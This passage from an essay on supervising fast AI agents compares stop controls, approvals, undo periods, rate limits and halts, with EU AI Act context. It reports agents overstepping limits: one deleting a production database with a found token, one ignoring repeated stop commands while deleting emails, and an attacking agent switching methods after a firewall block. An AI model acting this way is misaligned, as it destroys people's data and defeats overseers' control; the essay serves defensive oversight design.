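An automatic defence is fast enough to block a single action, but the agent may try something else. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a case that the security company CrowdStrike traced to a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Access controls or a firewall blocked the attacking agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later it switched to another method. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. A person who took 30 seconds to respond to an alert would have been too late to prevent the switch but could have prevented the theft. A supervisor therefore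 needs to act before the first serious harm, which may come long after the first bad action. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes another intrusion, which took just under ten hours. Even an intrusion that slow could begin and end between checks if a team reads its alerts only once each morning.

Sometimes an agent's first bad action does all the harm. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder's account, in which a single command also removed the backups and customers lost service for 30 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, says the agent was working on something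 unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a valid request to delete the data. Railway later recovered everything from copies that had only appeared to be gone. Because a single action did the damage, no supervisor could have responded quickly enough to prevent it.

In another case, the supervisor responded within minutes, but the agent didn't stop. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop (exchange reproduced in Willison, 2026). It went on deleting, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. By then it had deleted hundreds of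 e-mails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

### Approvals and undo periods

To compare the available measures, suppose the agent that takes 10 actions a second has a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to stop it and 20 seconds to review one action.

| Measure | Actions per second in normal work | Bad actions before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
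| Stop control only | 10 | 300 |
| Rate limit of one action a second | 1 | 30 |
| Approval of every action | 0.05 | None, if the reviewer catches the first |
| Approval of one action in a hundred | 3.3 | None if the reviewer sees the bad ones first, otherwise about 100 |
| Automatic halt after 20 errors | 10 | 20, if the software recognises them |

Requiring a person to approve each action restores turn-taking, because the agent waits while the person decides. This works well if the environment doesn't change during the review, as is usually true of a folder of program files. If the environment does change, the review adds to the delay before the agent acts. In the flipping-light example, at ten frames a second, a review of only two and a half seconds would leave the agent hardly better than guessing. A supervisor can still approve something that stays valid longer, such as permission to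 sell up to 1,000 shares at no less than $50 each.

Approving everything also takes too many people. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can check 1,440 actions, which the agent could produce in under two and a half minutes. The reviewer may stop reading them properly long before the end of the day. Requiring approval therefore makes sense mainly for the small share of actions that are hard to reverse, and something other than the agent has to enforce the requirement. Yue's rule was a sentence in a conversation, so it was lost when the agent condensed that conversation. Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only on its website, and the agent used the programming interface.

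After the incident, Railway gave users of its programming interface 48 hours to undo a deletion, as its website already did. The agent can keep working at full speed while the environment waits before making a deletion permanent, so even a supervisor who checks once a day has time to respond. The delay requires some extra storage, which is a small burden compared with a 30-hour outage, but it can't be applied to a robot's movement or an e-mail that has already been sent.

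### Limits and automatic halts

The formula implies a rate limit. If an organisation can tolerate B bad actions and takes T seconds to respond, the agent may take at most B/T actions a second. With a response time of 30 seconds and a tolerance of five bad actions, that is one action every six seconds, a sixtieth of the agent's normal speed. This may be acceptable for an agent that issues refunds, but Knight could not have run its trading business at that speed.

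A limit on the total size of an agent's actions doesn't slow the agent down until the agent reaches it. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked this way if it had been enforced on the router, though a limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading. The SEC names another check that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. Neither check would have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent made only one deletion, which is not an unusual number. A token with narrower access would have helped. The one the agent found gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project.

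Limits are also easier to enforce on a fixed program than on an agent that looks for alternatives. Any barrier would have stopped Knight's router. An agent trying to finish its task may split a large order into several that each stay below the limit, or try another route, as the one in Argentina did. A limit on the combined effect of all the agent's actions is harder to get around than a limit on one kind of command.

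Automatic halts go further and make the environment wait. In 2010, the futures contract and the shares in its index fell together until the five-second pause. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, later testified that the contract then stopped falling while share prices kept dropping. It believes the pause helped the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and we can't rule out from a single event that prices would have turned anyway, but the difference between the two markets is decent evidence for it.

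Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is going on, so the pause seems to have worked by giving other traders and their programs time to place new orders. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later mechanism of the same name, on the same exchange, that makes this purpose explicit. While the mechanism holds up trades in options linked to a fast-moving contract, customers can still enter, change and cancel orders. It also cancels the bulk price quotes already in the system, which would otherwise be out of date when trading resumed.

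A halt stops only the activity it covers. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, but orders went to other exchanges, where prices kept falling. CME Group notes that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had paused. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices move too far. Similarly, if a company suspends an agent's account on one service, the agent can keep acting on others where its tokens still work.

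Halts also stop people who are doing nothing wrong. If a false alarm stops the agent in the table for ten minutes, the agent misses 6,000 actions. A halt that prevents 280 bad actions once a year but goes off by mistake every day is worthwhile only if those actions are very harmful.

### Stop buttons and the EU AI Act

A stop control doesn't interfere with normal operation, but it prevents none of the 300 actions in the example. It only replaces the agent's next action with the default action, so its safety depends on that default. Stopping a file search is harmless, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave two incomplete copies. When Knight's router stopped, the company still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

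The control also has to work without relying on the agent to respond. Yue's messages went to the program she was trying to stop. In the emergency-stop experiments with a robot arm, even an agent trained to stop reacted late because learning took up its time. A switch that cuts off the agent's access or power avoids both problems.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The system must then halt in a safe state, which in effect requires a safe default action. The article sets no maximum response time and no limit on what the system may do before it halts.

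Companies have more time to comply than the original law gave them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing several obligations, including human oversight (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An ordinary coding agent or order router would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have covered PocketOS or Knight.

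The US market access rule is stricter about timing, which matters most for fast systems. It requires controls that act before an order reaches the market, whereas a stop button acts after someone has noticed a problem. An organisation that relies on a stop button can test it with a drill, by planting a harmless fault without telling the supervisor and counting the agent's actions until the stop takes effect. If the agent takes 300 actions, the organisation has to decide whether it could tolerate 300 real mistakes.
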